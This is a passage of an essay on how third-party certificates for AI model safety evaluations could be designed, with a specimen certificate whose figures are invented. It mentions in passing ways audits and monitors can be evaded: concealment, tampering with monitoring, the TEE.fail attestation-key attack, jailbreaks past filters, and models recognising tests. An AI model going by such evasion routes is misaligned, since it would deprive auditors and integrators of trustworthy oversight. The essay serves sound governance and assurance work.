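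A hash identifies a file but doesn't show where it came from. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) states that nobody can repeat a training run and get exactly the same weights, so a matching hash can't confirm that the developer trained the model as described. A certificate based on a hash should therefore not certify how the model was trained.

The certificate should also list the models it doesn't cover. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of "portfolio blindness", where an auditor examines a company's best-behaved system and readers assume the rest are similar. If the API sometimes passes a flagged question to an older model, a certificate for the newer one doesn't cover the older model's answer.

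The certificate would also have to make a claim specific enough that evidence could refute it. No single event could refute "Model A is suitable for education". A better claim, which another team could test, would be that with the default filters on, Model A gives harmful detail in reply to fewer than 1% of requests like those in a stated test set.

### The tests and the results

To show how hard the testers tried, the certificate should give the number of attempts, the hours experts spent, the tools they had (including any literature search), and how many runs they discarded and why.

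A certificate would have to report a confidence interval with each result. Suppose the limit for harmful answers is 1%, and a model gives 4 harmful answers to 500 requests. The measured rate is 0.8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.0%, so the test doesn't establish that the true rate is below the limit. With 8 harmful answers to 2,000 requests, the rate is 0.4% and the interval is about 0.2% to 0.8%, which does support that claim.

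Results with the safeguards off matter too. Two models might both give harmful answers 0.4% of the time with their filters on, but 3% and 73% of the time with them off. The second model depends almost entirely on its filters, so a new jailbreak that got past them would do much more damage.

The evaluator should also list the relevant tests it didn't run and explain why, so that readers don't have to guess what a missing result means. If the developer refused access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors count the refusal as evidence against the developer, as financial auditors sometimes do.

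### The tester and the terms

The certificate should state who chose the evaluator, who paid it and how much of its income comes from the developer, because auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly when the factory wasn't their client. Financial auditors often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that an AI evaluator could stay below that, because there are so few leading developers to work for, but the figure would still be useful to readers. The certificate should also state the evaluator's level of access and how many working days it had.

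The conditions of use should be specific enough for an integrator to check, unlike Celotex's. For example, the certificate could state that the refusal results do not apply to a model that has been trained further, and that an integrator who adds document search should repeat 200 of the test questions.

A certificate also needs an expiry date and a list of changes that void it sooner. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents, lists many possible triggers in its *Response to Consultation* (2026), a submission to the Financial Stability Board. They include changes to the model version, safety settings, system prompt, document sources, tools, hosting and type of customer. AIUC generally prefers to reassess only what a change affects.

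It is harder to settle how large a change should count. AIUC's standard gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of a change that needs formal approval. That threshold would be far too loose for refusals. If a model's rate of safe answers fell from 99.6% to 95%, the change would be less than 5%, but the model would give more than 12 times as many harmful answers. The trigger for a safety result should depend on the number of failures.

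Integrators also need to know when a certificate lapses or the evaluator withdraws it. The issuer could keep a register of integrators that rely on the certificate and write to them within, say, two working days, much as American drug suppliers must tell their customers about changes.

The register would also help with liability, because the evaluator would know who was relying on its work and could accept liability to those companies for careless testing, up to a fixed amount each. Without a cap, 1,000 integrators that each lost $150,000 could claim $150 million from an evaluator that had earned perhaps $500,000 for the tests. The developer should separately warrant that the records it gave the evaluator were accurate and complete.

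### What existing schemes certify

Developers and integrators can already get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers an organisation's procedures. The scope statement in ISO's *Information technology* (2023) refers to an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. The "organisation" can be a single department, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. ISO (2025) has since published requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. A certifier might confirm that a developer has a procedure for assessing chemical risks and follows it, but it wouldn't certify the result of that assessment for any particular model.

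AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, covers the integrator's side. It applies to a particular AI agent together with its prompts, tools and permissions, so a university might ask the chemistry company for a certificate before buying the assistant. The standard requires expert third parties to test for harmful answers, invented facts and unsafe tool use at least every three months. AIUC does the technical testing, while accredited firms such as BSI, the British standards company, audit the operational controls.

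AIUC-1 helps much less with weapons. Under requirement F002, on catastrophic misuse, the main evidence is the model developer's own test results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The chemistry company could therefore pay for a certificate to fill a gap in its knowledge, only for the auditor to look at the same system card the company had already read. AIUC itself argues that assessing the model alone can't show that a product is properly controlled, and that certification does not relieve the customer of its own responsibility.

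The scheme also has conflicts of interest. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that the company seeking certification decides which agent to submit and picks the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. In *What is AIUC-1?*, Sigman (2026) describes how AIUC also helps customers fix weaknesses before it tests their agents. Sigman works for Schellman, one of the accredited auditors.

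AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. This is a fair argument for common failures, such as an agent paying the wrong refunds. It is weaker for a chemical attack, which might never happen while the insurer collects premiums, or might cost far more than the insurer could pay.

Brundage and colleagues propose a broader system with four levels of assurance, in which audits increasingly cover the whole company. Brundage works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. The cost estimates in the table are the researchers' own and very uncertain.

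| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor does | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests one system through an API, with filters on and off, and reads some internal documents | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Repeats a sample of the developer's tests, interviews staff, and checks that the audited model is the one in service | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
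| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Monitors continuously, with access to all the weights and authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Uses tamper-evident logs, inspects hardware and makes unannounced visits | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Level 1 is possible now, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year if developers and auditors invested in it, and level 3 in early 2027 at best. Level 2 would help the chemistry company most, because the auditor would look for cherry-picked results and check the version being served. From level 3 up, someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditor, and certificates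 would automatically lose their status after a material change. But they acknowledge that there is no agreement on what counts as a material change for AI.

The levels describe how sure an auditor can be, but they don't set a standard for the model to meet. An auditor could conclude at level 3 that a company's safeguards are terrible.

Audit cards are a template for reporting an evaluation, with no issuer and no pass mark. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, ask evaluators to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The card also covers who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, their access and resources, the integrity of the process (how they got the job and who paid them), and any outside review. It includes "obsolescence criteria", which are changes, such as substantial fine-tuning, that would make the findings out of date.

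The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, from 0 for no information to 2 for a thorough account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Only three reports, all from developers, scored above zero for integrity, while those from METR, Apollo Research and the British institute scored zero. These evaluators may be independent, but a reader couldn't have confirmed it from the reports. The scores measure only disclosure, so an evaluator that disclosed that it had no outside review and explained why could get full marks for that item.

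| Line of the certificate | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | AVERI's levels | Audit cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version and set-up | No | The agent that the vendor submits | Yes, compared with the served model from level 2 | Scope of the evaluation |
| Claim that could be false | About procedures | About the agent's controls | Yes | Goal and meaning of the scores |
| Methods and effort | No | Yes, for the product | Yes | Yes |
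| Results with and without safeguards | No | Mostly with | Both possible | Depends on the evaluation |
| What nobody tested | No | Limits of the chosen scope | Yes | Yes |
| Tester, access and pay | Certifying body | Named auditor, whom the vendor chooses | Yes, with stricter rules at higher levels | Yes |
| Conditions of use | No | The approved set-up | Yes | Assumptions |
| Expiry and voiding changes | Not tied to a model | Annual audit and quarterly tests | Automatic downgrade at level 3 | Yes, if the evaluator sets them |
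| Notice to integrators | No | No specific duty to a supplier's customers | A flag or downgrade | Contact details and corrections |
| Liability to integrators | No | Insurance for the certified agent | Legal protection for careful auditors | No |

The AVERI proposal and audit cards come closest to a certificate for the model, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation because Reuel and Stephen Casper worked on both. The AVERI proposal also lists two contributors from AIUC.

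### Proving a test without revealing it

The most valuable lines are also the most secret. The developer doesn't want to hand over its weights, while the evaluator doesn't want the developer to see its questions, which might end up in training data. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem. Let *P*ᴍ be the information the developer wants to keep private and *R*ᴇ the information the evaluator needs from it. *P*ᴇ and *R*ᴍ are the same sets with the roles reversed. The problem arises when

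*P*ᴍ ∩ *R*ᴇ ≠ ∅ and *P*ᴇ ∩ *R*ᴍ ≠ ∅

A test needs both the model, which the developer wants to hide, and the questions, which the tester wants to hide. An ordinary API protects only the model, because every question passes through the developer's computers. That helps explain why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI, and not on the set that the test's makers keep fully hidden.

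Trusted hardware can protect both. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called an enclave, that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. A test would go roughly like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the testing program, and someone loads it into the enclave.
2. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called an attestation.
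3. Both sides check the attestation. The developer then sends its encrypted weights and the evaluator its encrypted questions.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the scores, along with signed hashes of the weights, the questions and the program.

If the developer later also served the model from an enclave, each reply could include the same hash of the weights. An integrator would then have the chain of custody that providers don't offer today.

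*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that the chips' protected mode slowed most typical requests by less than 7%. The largest model tested, a version of Llama 3.1, had 70 billion parameters. The study measured speed and did not include an audit. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried mutually private evaluations on Nvidia's H100 chips with software called PySyft, but Brundage and colleagues report that these tests have so far involved only small systems that no customer uses.

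Everyone still has to trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers published *TEE.fail*, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory with equipment that costs less than $1,000. They used it to extract attestation keys. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, but the party with a reason to cheat may own the data centre. Running the test on a third party's computers would be safer.

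A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a chip. It lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the steps would be:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can't later substitute other weights without detection.
2. The evaluator supplies the questions, and the developer runs the model on them.
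3. Software turns the model's calculations into a large set of equations. The developer uses them to produce a proof that the committed weights gave those answers.
4. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Such proofs are slow to produce. In *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that rate, a test with 2,000 questions would take about three weeks. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, the same test on a model with a trillion parameters would take more than four years of computing, though many machines could share the work. Faster methods may well have appeared since, but trusted hardware is much closer to practical use on large models.

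The proof also doesn't hide the questions from the developer, which has to run the model on them, though it can hide them from the public. To hide them from the developer too, the evaluator would need an enclave or further cryptography that is even slower.

Neither method shows that the test was good. Even a perfect proof that a model scored 2% is poor evidence if the questions were badly chosen. Such a proof also can't rule out unreported runs or the possibility that the model recognised the test. Human experts who attack a model over several days would have to work through the enclave too, and someone would still have to judge whether their results were dangerous.

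### A specimen certificate

The certificate below is for the model inside the chemistry assistant. The model, evaluator and figures are all invented. The last column shows whether a willing developer and a competent evaluator could complete each line in December 2026.

| Certificate of test results: Model A | Entry | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Version and set-up | Model A, snapshot of 3 November 2026, through the developer's API. Chemical filter version 7 on, no hidden system prompt. Hash of the weights on file. Older fallback model not covered. | Partly. The developer can state this, but outsiders can't confirm what it serves. |
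| 2. Claim | The model gives harmful chemical detail in reply to fewer than 1% of requests like those in the test set. | Yes |
| 3. Methods and effort | Six chemists wrote 2,000 separate requests, and two others graded every answer. Specialists also attacked the model for 300 hours. All testers had a literature search. No discarded runs. | Yes |
| 4. Results, with 95% intervals | Filters on: 8 harmful answers in 2,000, or 0.4% (0.2% to 0.8%). Helpful-only version, filters off: 1,460 in 2,000, or 73% (71% to 75%). Attackers obtained harmful detail twice with filters on. The model refused 54 of 1,500 ordinary chemistry questions, or 3.6% (about 3% to 5%). | Yes, with access to a helpful-only version |
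| 5. Not tested | How much the model would help a person make a weapon. Languages other than English. Control of laboratory equipment. Whether the model recognised the tests. | Yes |
| 6. Tester | Evaluator B, drawn at random from an approved list and paid from a central fund. 25 working days. No other income from the developer. | Partly. The evaluator can state its access and income, but no such list or fund exists. |
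| 7. Conditions of use | Default filters on. No further training. If the product searches documents, the integrator repeats 200 supplied questions and finds no more than 2 harmful answers. | Partly. The evaluator can write conditions, but may not know which features of a product matter. |
| 8. Expiry | 3 May 2027, or on any change to the weights. After a filter change, valid only if the evaluator repeats the full set within five days and the claim still holds. | Partly. No agreed rule exists for material changes. |
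| 9. Notice | Email to every registered integrator within two working days of a withdrawal. | Yes, by contract |
| 10. Liability | The developer warrants its records. The evaluator is liable to registered integrators for careless testing, up to $50,000 each. | Partly. The parties could agree to this, but standard terms offer nothing like it. |

Much of this is possible with today's methods, but current practice falls far short. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, outsiders supplied those settings 16.6% of the time and developers never did. Some of the gaps could come from the software that gathered the data, and most of the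 tests measure general ability, not safety.

The researchers also found that 98.2% of model-test pairs had a result from only one party. When several organisations reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. The chemistry company should therefore be cautious about any figure in a certificate until a second evaluator has reproduced it.

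The chemistry company needs the 73% on line 4 to know that the filters provide nearly all the protection and that it must never switch them off to reduce refusals. A developer would probably prefer to leave the figure out because it might frighten customers.

### Do models change too fast?

Claude Fable 5 had a successor within three months. If an evaluator started work on such a model on release day and took six weeks, the certificate would arrive about halfway through the model's time as the newest version. Filters change even more often. A certificate would hardly ever be valid if it lapsed with every change, but it would be misleading if it stayed in force regardless of what changed.

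The timing problem is manageable if the evaluator starts before release and integrators can pin a version. A certificate would give some integrators a reason to stay on the older model until the evaluator had tested the new one. A large developer could also afford the audits. Four level 1 audits a year would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, which is less than 0.5% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

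Urgent filter changes are harder, because a patch for a new jailbreak can't wait for a new certificate. Line 8 of the specimen gives the evaluator five days to repeat the automated tests, and integrators would know that the certificate was under review during that time. The 300 hours of expert attacks would take too long to repeat after each change, so their result would gradually become less relevant, and the certificate should date it separately.

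### Would a certificate protect careless firms?

If a student used the assistant to hurt someone, the developer and the chemistry company would both present the certificate in court as evidence that they had been careful. They might also be less careful because they had the certificate, as the firms that refurbished Grenfell Tower were with theirs.

This is a good argument against giving certified firms immunity. A court can treat the certificate as evidence only about the claim on line 2. The chemistry company could reasonably rely on it for the model's refusal rate through the API. The certificate would not protect the company if it had trained the model further, because that breaks a condition, or if the assistant recommended the wrong gloves, because nobody had certified its advice on gloves. AIUC similarly thinks banks should remain accountable for their own AI, whatever certificates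 they or their suppliers hold.

But developers will want something in return for publishing figures like the 73%. Regulators could offer lower penalties for weaknesses that a developer discloses and fixes promptly, as the EPA does for some polluters. Evaluators also need some protection, because otherwise a developer could threaten to sue them over an honest but unfavourable result. Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for auditors who follow good practice, designed so that injured people can still recover their losses.

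### Can anyone set a pass mark?

The science can't yet support a certificate for the worst risks, because nobody can show that a model with a 0.4% rate of harmful answers is safe enough, or that one with 1.2% isn't. One complete answer to the wrong person could do more harm than a hundred vague ones. A pass mark would also give developers a target to train towards, which might improve the score without making the model any safer.

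The 1% in the specimen is therefore a precise claim, not a judgement that 1% is acceptable. The evaluator could print this distinction on the certificate, but buyers may still treat any official-looking document as a seal of approval. For that reason, "certificate of test results" is a better title than "safety certificate", and the developer's contract should forbid it from advertising the model as "certified safe".

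Some everyday properties could have a real pass mark sooner. Chemists broadly agree on which gloves to wear for a given solvent and which kinds of waste must not share a container. A professional society could write a few thousand such questions, keep most of them secret and decide how many errors to tolerate in a teaching assistant, as it might for a human demonstrator. The certificate would have to cover the finished assistant, since a department's own procedures can change the advice it gives.

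For dangerous chemistry, an honest certificate could state only that a named evaluator, with specified access and time, tested a named version and got the reported results, and that those results apply under specified conditions until a specified date. The chemistry company would still have to decide whether 8 harmful answers in 2,000 was good enough for its students. It could at least ask a second supplier the same question and compare the replies.
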